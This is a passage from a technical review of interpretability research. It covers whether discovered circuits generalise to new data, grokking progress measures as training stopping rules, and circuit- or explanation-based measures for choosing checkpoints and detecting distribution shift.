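One large drop does not show up in the averages. In the largest model, circuits from the two common-word bands scored 71.7% on rarer words, while circuits from the rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words. The intact model was at least 92.9% accurate in every band. A researcher who relied on a common-word circuit would conclude that the model is bad at copying rarer words, the same mistake that Friedman and colleagues' copies would cause.

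Makou and colleagues attribute the drop to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words keep more edges, including most of those in the common-word circuits. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, the circuits for rarer words were not systematically larger, and in four of the five models the asymmetry was reversed. A circuit can therefore fail on new data because the search removed too many edges, even if the model uses the same mechanism on both kinds of data.

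### Tests that separate the two cases

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests several checks for deciding whether two circuits reflect different computations.

- Repeat the search on new samples from the same condition. Without this baseline, an overlap of 0.366 would look like strong evidence of specialisation.
- Test every circuit on every condition, in both directions, and check that the intact model can still do the task.
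- Keep only the edges that the search selected. Many studies instead keep all outgoing connections from any component in the circuit. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of the edges shared by all five conditions by 85 points, enough to make an incomplete circuit look faithful.
- Swap activations between conditions. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time for every pair of frequency bands. If the swap comes after the model has found the answer, however, it would succeed however the model found it.
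- Try the same tests on a model known to use two mechanisms. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt under one cue and recall a memorised answer under another. Ablations confirmed that six of them used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference.

The tests could not reliably detect a circuit's advantage on its own band if it was smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 points, and they did not cover specialisation within a component or at particular positions in the text.

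Other tasks do show real separation. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) groups a task's examples into clusters and finds a circuit for each. In one example from Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for problems with three operands (the numbers to combine) also worked on problems with two, but the two-operand circuit worked only on two-operand problems. In another example, neither circuit worked on the other's data. One-way transfer is hard to interpret by itself, since Makou and colleagues found it between circuits of different sizes. Failure in both directions is better evidence of two mechanisms when the circuits are equal in size and each works well on its own data.

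### Certified Circuits and what its guarantee covers

Another response to unstable circuits is to remove the unstable parts. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) runs an existing search many times on random subsets of the data and keeps only the components that the search selects almost every time. In the standard setting for images, each run deletes each example with probability p = 0.6. After 1,000 runs, a component is included in the circuit if it can be concluded with high confidence that the search would select it more than τ = 95% of the time.

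They prove that these decisions are stable if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

The formula follows from how often a run deletes all the edited examples. This happens with probability pʳ for r particular examples, and editing them cannot affect such a run. The share of runs that select a component can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. With one edit, a share of 95% could fall to 55%, which is still a majority. With two edits, it could fall to 31%, so the guarantee covers only one edit (r = 1). It ensures only that the component keeps a majority, which is less than the 95% it needed to enter the circuit.

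Anani and colleagues also report guarantees for up to 59 edits, but by the same formula each run must then delete almost 99% of the examples, which requires a large dataset. All of these guarantees cover changes to the data used to find the circuit, not whether the circuit will work on other kinds of data.

In a separate test, researchers found a circuit for each of 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-101, an image classifier, and ran each circuit with the rest of the network set to zero. ImageNet-C contains corrupted images, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

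| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% |

The certified circuits were also smaller. On GPT-2 small, they used fewer edges than ordinary EAP-IG circuits and matched or slightly exceeded their accuracy, including on shifted prompts.

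The image results are harder to interpret than they look, because Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class. A "crocodile" circuit that output "crocodile" for every picture would score 100%. They also tried a range of circuit sizes and reported the best score on each test set. In their visualisations for "digital watch", the retained neurons responded to watch faces, while the discarded ones often responded to hands and wrists. This supports their view that the method removes misleading cues, but the visualisations don't measure how often a circuit detects its class in pictures of something else.

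More importantly, these scores measure accuracy, not agreement with the model. On ImageNet-A, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were wrong 6% of the time, so they could have agreed on at most 13% of the pictures. The circuits may show which parts of the network carry useful information about a class, but they are far too accurate to predict what the network will do on ImageNet-A.

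### What a claim about new data needs

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a general gap between the evidence interpretability researchers collect and the claims they make. It uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question: whether two things occur together, what happens if we change one of them, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

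Activation patching gives evidence at the second level. If changing a layer's activations makes a model refuse harmful requests, intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. This does not show that the layer is the only mechanism for refusal, or that the intervention will work on new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. They describe these mismatches only as potential gaps, and the count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes".

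They ask researchers to state the quantity they want to know, the interventions they used and the explanations that fit their evidence equally well. A claim about new data also needs a reason to expect the measured effect to carry over, which causal theorists call transportability. For the four-dimensional copy, the quantity is its agreement with the original on deeper brackets. The evidence from familiar data fits two explanations, that the head uses the same four directions at every depth or that it needs others for deeper brackets. Only the first would justify claiming that the copy agrees with the original on deeper brackets, and a test on deeper sequences could rule that explanation out.

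Joshi and colleagues attribute to Nanda and others the competing view that interpretability should be judged by whether it helps with well-chosen practical tasks. They reply that success on such a task predicts success elsewhere only if the task rules out explanations that would fail elsewhere. The objection is fair, but their own framework doesn't yet predict success elsewhere. They acknowledge that guarantees at the third level are exceptionally difficult to obtain, and leave open whether transportability conditions can predict where a change to a model will generalise.

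A stopping rule compares checkpoints with different weights, but agreement between a simplified copy and the finished model, even on new inputs, is evidence about only one checkpoint. To justify the rule, a developer would also have to show that the measure tracks the model's behaviour on new data over the course of training.

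## Grokking: internal progress measures as a signal to stop

In grokking, a network gets every training example right early on, does badly on new examples for thousands of further steps, and then quickly generalises. Power and colleagues first reported the effect in 2022, in small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. Grokking is a good test for an internal stopping criterion because anyone relying on training accuracy would stop far too early, and test accuracy during the delay doesn't indicate that more training will help.

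In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm that one such network learns, used it to define two measures, and computed them throughout training.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. Given two numbers from 0 to 112, it should output their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Each step used the whole training set, so one step is one epoch. They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around step 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%.

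The trained network represents numbers as positions on a circle. If 113 steps make one full turn, then 150 steps end at the same point as 37 steps, so adding angles subtracts the 113 automatically. The network does this at several frequencies, w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number.

1. The embedding, which turns each input number into a vector, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values and combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

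   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. For each candidate answer c, the output layer computes

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

   which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. The network adds these cosines over its frequencies to get the logit for c.

A single frequency would separate the candidate answers poorly. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right one. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The main network used five key frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

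The evidence for this account is unusually strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything from the logits except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions through which the MLP passes on the key frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

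### Restricted and excluded loss

For each candidate answer, the logits over all pairs (a, b) form a 113 × 113 grid. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites this grid as a constant plus a sum of waves in a and b. The algorithm needs only 20 of these waves, the four products of sines and cosines in step 2 for each of the five key frequencies. Both measures come from editing the logits in this form:

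restricted loss = loss when only the constant and the 20 key waves remain

excluded loss = loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed and everything else remains

Restricted loss falls as the rotation algorithm becomes able to do the task by itself. Excluded loss measures how well the network would do on its training data without that algorithm. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, so removing five frequencies barely harms a network that has only memorised. Excluded loss is high if the network relies on the algorithm.

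### The three phases

| Phase | Steps | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

For 8,000 steps, the ordinary losses hardly change while the network shifts from memorising its training answers to computing them with the rotation algorithm. The sum of the squared weights falls during this period, and Nanda and colleagues infer that weight decay drives the shift, because the rotation algorithm can reach the same training loss with smaller weights. Once the algorithm is in place, the memorised answers do little to reduce the training loss but still add to the sum of squared weights, so weight decay removes them. Test accuracy jumps during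 this cleanup, after the network has learned the algorithm.

### A rule that stops too early

A developer might use these measures to stop training once the circuit has formed. Excluded loss is the most convenient because it needs correct answers only for the training pairs. The developer could stop when excluded loss has risen well above its minimum and then stayed level for 500 steps.

Excluded loss falls during memorisation, so the rule correctly lets training continue. It rises during circuit formation, and training still continues. Excluded loss levels off around step 9,400, and the rule ends training near step 9,900, early in cleanup. The developer would have a network that contains the right algorithm but still fails on many new pairs. A looser rule that stopped at the first clear rise in excluded loss would end training soon after step 1,400.

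The network fails because its output adds the circuit's contribution to that of any other remaining components. In an invented example, the circuit puts the right answer for an unseen pair 6 logits ahead of a wrong one, but leftover memorising components raise the wrong one by 9, so the network answers wrongly. If weight decay shrinks that 9 to 3, the network answers correctly, although the circuit has not changed. The problem doesn't show up in the training loss because the memorising components also favour the right answer on training pairs.

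Waiting 5,000 steps after excluded loss levels off would have worked in this run, but success would then depend mostly on the length of the wait, which nobody would know beforehand. A better rule would also check the rest of the network. The developer could run the full and restricted networks on unseen pairs and continue training until their outputs agree, without needing the correct answers. This resembles the strictness loss behind InterpBench, which penalised any effect from outside the intended circuit. Nanda and colleagues did not test such a rule.

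Another option is to remove everything except the key frequencies by hand. The edited network became accurate on new pairs before the intact network did, so a developer who treated the edited network's accuracy as the intact network's would stop training too early.

The measures may be more useful for deciding to continue training than to stop. At step 5,000, test loss shows no progress, but excluded loss is rising. Nanda and colleagues also trained a network without weight decay. Its excluded loss did not rise, and it never generalised. A developer watching both runs could have told which one to keep training, but not for how long, since Nanda and colleagues say they have no threshold for predicting when the jump will come.

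### Frequencies known only afterwards

Both measures depend on the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found by examining the finished network. During the first run, nobody could have known which five of the 56 possible frequencies to keep. The curves explain that run, but the researchers computed them afterwards from saved checkpoints and could not have used them to guide it.

The list of frequencies doesn't carry over to a second run either. A network trained the same way from another random starting point used k = 2, 9, 19 and 31, none of which are among the original five frequencies. The steps at which circuit formation and cleanup ended also varied across the five networks of this design, though all of them finished memorising by about step 1,400.

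Nanda and colleagues varied the number of layers, the modulus and the share of pairs used for training, and every network that had weight decay and generalised used some version of the algorithm. For later runs, they suggest computing the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value, which doesn't require knowing the final network. They report that the resulting curves look broadly similar.

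A developer could therefore reuse the measure when retraining on the same kind of task with a similar method, after checking on a few complete runs how long before test accuracy it improves. The measure can become unreliable if the training method changes. Nanda and colleagues also tracked how concentrated the embedding is on a few frequencies, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for an even spread and approaches 1 when a few frequencies dominate. The coefficient was about 0.76 in a network trained on 40% of the pairs with weight decay, but between 0.19 and 0.26 in networks that generalised with dropout, a method that randomly switches off neurons during training. A rule to stop training when the coefficient reached 0.7 would never have stopped the dropout runs, although some of them solved the task almost perfectly.

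### A parity task with almost no warning

A researcher who knows the correct rule in advance can define restricted loss without a finished network. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, did this for networks that classify whether two numbers from a set of 48 have the same parity. The correct outputs form a checkerboard over the 48 × 48 grid of inputs. Restricted loss is computed from only the average logit and the checkerboard part of the output, and excluded loss is computed with the checkerboard part removed.

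In four runs, restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole delay and began to fall only about 50 epochs before ordinary test loss did. That is very little warning, given that in one example run the network fitted its training data by epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy around epoch 9,600. Excluded loss rose only around the time the network generalised. A measure of the checkerboard pattern inside a hidden layer was just as late, so the problem was not limited to measures based on the network's outputs. The size of the weights gave no signal either, staying within about 4% of its starting value throughout the delay across 30 runs of this task.

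Lin and Wang selected only the 105 of 1,000 runs that had a long delay and a sharp improvement, so gradual progress may be more common in the runs they left out. Even so, the long warning in modular addition is evidently not a general property of grokking.

They did find an earlier signal by changing the weight decay for 500 epochs, restoring it and recording when the network generalised. Early in the delay, the size of the change had no consistent effect. From about 4,000 epochs before the network reached 90% test accuracy, stronger weight decay reliably made it generalise sooner and weaker weight decay made it generalise later. But they had to train each altered copy until it generalised, and a single run required 3,310 copies. The method can be used to study the delay, but it takes far too much compute to serve as a stopping criterion.

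### Same steps, different heads

Language models contain many circuits, and training can rearrange a circuit after it forms. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. It used EAP-IG to find the circuits for four simple tasks, including the John and Mary task and Greater-Than, at 154 checkpoints per model.

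Models generally stayed good at a task once they had learned it, but the heads responsible could change. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Successor heads raise the probability of the next item in a sequence and help with Greater-Than. Late in training, the main successor head lost that function as another head took it up.

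Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the algorithm had changed as well. They worked out the John and Mary circuit at the end of training and divided it into three steps: detecting the repeated name, steering attention away from it, and writing the answer. For each step they computed

importance = effect of ablating that step's heads / effect of ablating every component that could influence the same point

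These values stayed stable once the circuit had formed. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer.

A rule based on structure might stop training when circuits from successive checkpoints share 90% of their components. Under this rule, the 160-million-parameter model would count as unstable when it lost a name mover at 30 billion tokens, although it still did the task in the same way. The circuit for choosing the pronoun "he" or "she" changed substantially even late in training. Méloux and colleagues also showed that the circuit found can change with the sample of prompts even when the model does not, so a strict rule might never be met.

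Under a rule based on function, we would check whether each of the three steps still contributes its share to the output. The John and Mary circuit would meet this condition soon after the name movers appear, which happened between 2 and 8 billion tokens. This rule is better for deciding whether a model has acquired one ability, and the same distinction matters when choosing among finished models. But meeting the condition is no reason to stop training a general language model, which still has most of its learning to do at 8 billion tokens.

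The functional rule also requires knowing the algorithm's steps, which Tigges and colleagues took from the finished model. But the larger models used nearly the same algorithm, so a developer could work out the steps in a small finished model and apply them while training a larger one. The match was imperfect, since the 160-million-parameter model did not use a type of head that the others used. Tigges and colleagues also caution that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

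### Structure that training leaves behind

A class-selective neuron responds strongly to one output class, such as pictures of dogs, and weakly to the others. Such neurons are easy to interpret, but *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites them as a cautionary example. It reports that Leavitt and Morcos (2021) found that selective neurons damage performance, and that Ranadive and colleagues (2023) explained this by showing that the neurons are a remnant of early training. A developer who treated high selectivity as a sign that an image classifier had learned its categories could therefore stop training while the network still relied on a temporary structure. A loss term that rewarded selectivity could preserve that structure.

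Induction heads, a less clear-cut example, form early in language models, at about the time the models get better at using patterns in their prompts. Biderman and colleagues cite later work in which models relied less on these heads as they memorised each task in their weights. The link between the measure and the ability was real when researchers discovered it but weakened with further training.

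Tracking a measure to the end of training can reveal such changes, but even a lasting correlation does not show that the structure produces the ability. Biderman and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues as evidence of causation. Chen and colleagues had noticed that language models suddenly develop an internal representation of syntax before their grammar improves. They changed when this structure appeared and confirmed that it caused the improvement. Such evidence would justify waiting for a structure to form, but it would not show that training can stop once it has.

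### Expert routing in a 7-billion-parameter model

Large language models usually see most of their training text only once, so the standard comparison between a memorised training set and a test set does not apply. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) instead groups grammar test examples by whether their critical phrase occurred word for word in the training text. It then compares when models of 35 to 130 million parameters master each group, which gives researchers a behavioural marker to compare with internal changes.

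*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) tested internal measures on a much larger model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Li and colleagues recorded which experts each training sample used most in every layer. Their pathway distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sample's list of experts into another's, averaged over pairs of samples. They expected this distance to fall as the model began to process related texts in the same way.

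The distance was computed on ten evenly spaced checkpoints and compared with benchmark accuracy, which was measured after light instruction tuning. A useful measure of distance or loss should have a correlation with accuracy close to −1.

| Benchmark | Pathway distance | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.95 | −0.04 | 0.48 |
| Code | −0.93 | −0.07 | 0.55 |
| Common sense | −0.98 | 0.64 | −0.58 |
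| Chemistry | −0.93 | 0.79 | −0.33 |

Pathway distance correlates with accuracy far more strongly than either loss does, and it can be computed without reverse-engineering an algorithm. But the correlations cover only the checkpoints after accuracy began rising steadily, so each rests on at most ten points. Over that stretch, almost anything that changes steadily during training will correlate strongly with accuracy.

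Li and colleagues present the measure as a way to monitor generalisation without benchmarks, and they did not test it as a stopping rule. A simple threshold would fail because pathway distance is also low at the very start of training, when most samples take nearly the same route. It rises as the model memorises individual samples and falls only later. Like restricted loss, the measure also depends on hindsight. Li and colleagues computed it on samples the model had already memorised, and they counted a sample as memorised only if, among other conditions, its loss stayed close to its value at the final checkpoint. A developer in the middle of training does not have that checkpoint and would have to choose the samples another way.

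## Choosing a checkpoint by its circuits or explanations

Developers apply a stopping rule during training, before the later checkpoints exist. If they can finish the run, they can instead compute a measure on every saved checkpoint and keep the one that scores best. They then do not have to guess how long to wait after a progress measure changes, as they would with the grokking networks. But the measure must still rank the checkpoints by how well they perform on data the developers do not have.

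### Picking the best of 100

Selection is a weak form of optimisation, and in a simple case we can calculate its effect. Suppose a developer has 100 independent checkpoints. Each has a quality Q, such as its accuracy on new data, and a score S from an interpretability measure. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and r is the correlation between them. Then

expected Q of the top-scoring checkpoint = r × expected value of the highest S

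The highest of 100 such scores is about 2.5 on average. If the score is equal parts quality and random error, r is 0.71 and the chosen checkpoint has an expected quality of about 1.8. A random choice would give 0, and choosing by quality itself would give about 2.5.

Suppose a distribution shift lowers the correlation to 0.2. The best score is still about 2.5, but the expected quality drops to 0.5. This is still better than the expected quality of a random choice, which would be higher only if the correlation became negative. The scores look the same before and after the shift, so the developer cannot detect the drop from them. Increasing the number of checkpoints to 1,000 raises the best score to about 3.2, but at a correlation of 0.2 this adds less than 0.15 to the expected quality.

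Real checkpoints from one run differ less than this, because each one develops from the one before. Suppose that any two checkpoints correlate at 0.9 in both quality and score. Differences between checkpoints then account for only a tenth of the variance, so they shrink to about 0.32 (√0.1) of their earlier size. The best score is then about 0.8 above the run's average. If r is 0.71 for the remaining differences, the expected gain in quality is about 0.6 instead of 1.8.

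The correlation r may also be much lower within a run than across unrelated models. Models with different architectures or pretraining can differ greatly in both quality and score, which can produce a high r. Checkpoints from one run share the same architecture and pretraining, so a measure has to detect finer differences between them.

### Deep and shallow paths in vision transformers

In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) used circuits to choose among vision transformers, image classifiers built on the same architecture as language models. They weighted every edge by the average KL divergence between the model's output without that edge and its normal output, rather than deciding whether each edge belongs to a circuit. They estimated these weights with EAP-IG and mean ablation, which requires images but no labels.

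They found that models which generalised well depended more on connections in the deep layers, while models which generalised badly depended more on shallow ones. Their explanation is that deep layers represent more abstract content and shallow layers pick up features specific to one kind of image. Dependency Depth Bias (DDB) expresses this as a ratio:

DDB = log( total weight of deep connections / total weight of shallow connections )

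If the deep connections have a total weight of 20 and the shallow ones a total of 1, DDB is about 3.0 with natural logarithms.

Peng and colleagues trained many classifiers on one type of image and tested them on others. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from different hospitals, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife pictures from cameras in different places. The average results below come from a third-party summary of *Inside-Out* and are for the version of DDB that counts only connections into the output. The summary's PACS figures agree with the twelve individual results in the supplement to *Inside-Out*. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on new data that a measure accounts for.

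| Dataset | DDB: R² | DDB: rank correlation | Best rival | Rival: R² | Rival: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.862 | 0.897 | Accuracy on familiar images | 0.765 | 0.878 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.748 | 0.820 | Thresholded confidence | 0.588 | 0.802 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.714 | 0.838 | Another version of DDB | 0.684 | 0.813 |

Thresholded confidence estimates accuracy from the share of predictions above a confidence level set on familiar data.

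The reported average improvement of 13.4% is a difference in points on a combined score, 0.766 for DDB against 0.632 for accuracy on familiar images. On PACS alone the difference is about four points. DDB helps less with choosing a model than with predicting its accuracy, because a choice depends only on the ranking, and the two measures' rank correlations on PACS and Camelyon17 differ by only about 0.02. DDB had the higher R² on 11 of the 12 PACS tasks, all except the shift from paintings to photographs, where it scored 0.957 and accuracy on familiar images scored 0.976.

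The models were also easier to tell apart than checkpoints would be, because they came from six starting points, five pretrained and one random. On new PACS domains, the randomly initialised models averaged 20% accuracy and one pretrained group averaged 24%, while the other four groups averaged between 66% and 70%. A measure that only separated the two weak groups from the rest would probably still correlate strongly with accuracy.

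*Inside-Out* also tracks DDB over training, which is closer to checkpoint selection. In models that generalised well, DDB rose from 2.6 to 4.1, meaning the deep connections went from about 13 times the weight of the shallow ones to about 60 times. In models that generalised badly, it stayed near −0.9. A developer could use this difference to drop an unpromising run. But if DDB rises until the end of training, selecting the checkpoint with the highest DDB is the same as keeping the last one, which a developer could do without the measure.

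### Circuit changes after deployment

After deployment there is usually only one model to watch, so Peng and colleagues use a different measure. Their Circuit Shift Score compares the model's circuit on familiar data with its circuit on incoming data. The most successful version ranks all the edges by weight on each dataset and measures how far the two rankings differ. A large difference should mean that accuracy has dropped.

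They tested this on one model per dataset. They used FMoW, a collection of satellite images, only in this experiment, and divided its later images by year and region.

| Dataset | Circuit Shift Score: R² | Circuit Shift Score: rank correlation | Best rival: R² | Best rival: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.912 | 0.983 | 0.645 | 0.617 |
| FMoW | 0.723 | 0.750 | 0.428 | 0.717 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.519 | 0.807 | 0.036 | 0.273 |
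| ImageNet | 0.953 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.957 |

The competing methods use only the model's outputs. The Camelyon17 result is the most impressive, because the best competing method was almost useless there and the test covered 34 slides. The PACS result is weaker than it looks because its nine test sets are random thirds of three domains, so the correlation comes from only three distinct shifts.

To set the alarm's threshold, Peng and colleagues apply 39 artificial corruptions, such as fog and blur, to familiar images and find the one that brings accuracy closest to the lowest acceptable level. They use the circuit score under that corruption as the threshold. This works if real shifts affect accuracy and circuits in the same proportion as artificial ones do, but a shift such as a new hospital or camera might not.

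Circuits can also flag errors on single inputs. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) further trains a model so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, then uses the resulting circuit's margin, its preference for one answer over another, to predict the original model's errors. The median AUROC was 0.894, compared with 0.645 for a circuit of the same size from the original model. Because the original model's own margin determines the errors in this test and would have scored 1, a high score partly shows that the condensed circuit imitates the original model well.

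### A ranking guarantee that needs many domains

DDB compares layers, but a model could keep the same balance between layers while sending information through different components. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, compare the circuits themselves (OOD stands for out-of-distribution). They find one circuit per class in each of two domains. If S_ij is the similarity between class i's circuit in one domain and class j's circuit in the other, the Circuit Alignment Score is

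CAS = average S_ij for i = j − average S_ij for i ≠ j

Suppose a classifier's cat circuits have a similarity of 0.8 between photographs and sketches, and its dog circuits 0.7, while the two cat–dog comparisons give 0.3 and 0.2. CAS is then 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. It falls if a class's circuit changes between domains or if the circuits of different classes become more alike.

Across 48 models on PACS, CAS had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the domain left out of training, compared with 0.58 for CKA, a common measure of how similar two sets of activations are. Banerjee and colleagues report that CAS also beat methods that use data from the new domain. Accuracy on familiar images is a stronger baseline than CKA. Its rank correlation averaged 0.88 across the PACS tasks in *Inside-Out*, but that paper used different models, so the figure is not directly comparable with the one for CAS.

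Banerjee and colleagues also prove a result about the ranking. Let m be the difference between two models' true average CAS and σ the standard deviation of that difference across domains. If someone computes CAS on M domains drawn at random, then

probability of ranking the two models wrongly ≤ σ² / (M × m²)

With m = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, the bound is 4 / M. With three domains it is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 10% takes 40 domains, and PACS has four in total.

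The theorem guarantees only that the measured ranking approaches the ranking by true average CAS. To extend the guarantee to a ranking by accuracy, Banerjee and colleagues assume that a model with higher average accuracy on new domains always has a higher average CAS. They support this assumption with experiments but do not prove it. A rank correlation of 0.88 indicates a strong tendency, but the guarantee requires the relation to hold for every pair of models.

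### Circuit stability within a task

Some of the most important shifts happen within a single task, such as when a model trained on short sums is given a longer one. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, suggests checking whether a model processes different inputs of a task in the same way, in which case its circuit is stable. If a model uses matching circuits for two-digit and three-digit addition, it may have a general method that extends to four digits. Different circuits would suggest that it learned each length separately.

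Sun studied arithmetic, evaluating true-or-false expressions, and answering questions about sports. Circuit stability predicted whether models could handle longer inputs, different structures and new combinations of familiar parts. Sun also found that chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning, can make circuits more stable. Stability therefore depends on the prompt as well as the weights, so comparing checkpoints would require keeping the prompting fixed.

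A stable circuit can still be wrong, since a model may apply the same faulty rule to every input. A circuit can also appear unstable because the search gives different results each time it is run. In vision transformers, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that only 34.5% of edges appeared in at least 90% of repeated searches on the same kind of data. Measuring circuit stability therefore also requires the baseline of repeated searches suggested by Makou and colleagues.

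*Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization* uses activation patching to measure how consistently a model's internal states respond when one part of an input changes. On two benchmarks that test new combinations of familiar words and phrases, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy. The models spanned four architectures, one of them modular by design, so some of the correlation may reflect the choice of architecture. As with DDB, it is unclear how well the measure would rank checkpoints that share an architecture.

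### Explanation quality in T-cell receptor prediction

In *Rational Multi-Modal Transformers for TCR-pMHC Prediction*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) chose among checkpoints of the same training run. T cells, a type of immune cell, detect infection when their receptors bind to fragments of foreign protein. The model takes the sequences of a receptor and a fragment and predicts whether they bind.

Li, Yin and colleagues checked the model's explanations against 274 crystal structures, which show where the two molecules touch. An attribution method ranks the amino acids in a sequence by importance. The hit rate is the share of the top-ranked quarter that are also among the quarter closest to the other molecule. For a sequence of 16 amino acids, three matches among the top four give a hit rate of 0.75. Random guessing would average 0.25.

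They trained for 500 epochs and, from epoch 300, compared choosing the checkpoint with the lowest training loss against choosing the one with the best explanations of how receptor and fragment interact. They tested the chosen checkpoints on an independent dataset that included fragments absent from training. The two rules did about equally well until epoch 350. After that, the explanation rule consistently picked checkpoints that generalised better, and its results varied less.

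Lowest training loss is a weak baseline. The loss barely changes late in training, so its lowest point may be mostly due to chance or may favour an overfitted checkpoint. Most developers would use accuracy on a validation set instead. Li, Yin and colleagues reasonably object that a validation set may not represent the full range of data, but they did not test their rule against one. The explanation rule also used extra information, 274 known binding pairs, which a developer could combine with some non-binding pairs to make a validation set.

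Another result from the same work suggests that explanation quality can fall without generalisation getting worse. When Li, Yin and colleagues added a further training objective to their best model, the average hit rate across the four receptor–fragment comparisons fell from 0.77 to 0.71 with one objective and to 0.67 with another. Performance on the independent test set did not fall, and rose by a statistically insignificant 0.005. Choosing among these three models by hit rate would have meant rejecting two that generalised just as well. Hit rate may still work for choosing a checkpoint within one run, where the training objective stays the same, but showing this would take more runs and a validation baseline.

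### A pattern that predicts a rule without producing it

The hit rate measures whether an explanation matches the physical world, and the circuit measures rely on estimates of what each edge causes. But a useful predictor might not need to be causal. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 270 small transformers that classify strings of brackets.

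The models' training data fit two rules for whether a string of brackets is valid. The counting rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires the brackets to close in the right order. Every training string satisfied both rules, like "(())", or neither, like "(()))". The new data contained only strings that satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule, such as "))((". All the models scored at least 99% on strings like those in training, but on the new strings some applied the counting rule and others the nesting rule.

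A few one-layer models instead judged new strings by their first bracket, although they didn't do this on familiar strings. Some models that ended up counting had gone through a similar phase during training, when they were already at least 99% accurate on familiar data. Two checkpoints from the same run can therefore look equally good on familiar data but treat new data differently. Developers would most want an internal measure in this situation.

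Li, Kaufmann and colleagues looked for attention heads that track nesting. If closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to some position in a string, the string has broken the nesting rule. They called a head hierarchical if its attention separated such positions from the others on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. Models with at least one hierarchical head usually followed the nesting rule on new data. This held for two-layer and three-layer models separately, and having such a head helped predict which models followed the rule even after accounting for their training settings.

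They then ablated the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. The effect depended on the type of hierarchical head:

- Violation-detecting heads always attend more to positions that break the rule. In models with these heads, ablation made the model follow the nesting rule less often on new strings, as one would expect if the heads help to apply it.
- Sign-matching heads attend to those positions only if the whole string ends with too many closing brackets. In models with these heads, ablation made the model follow the nesting rule more often.

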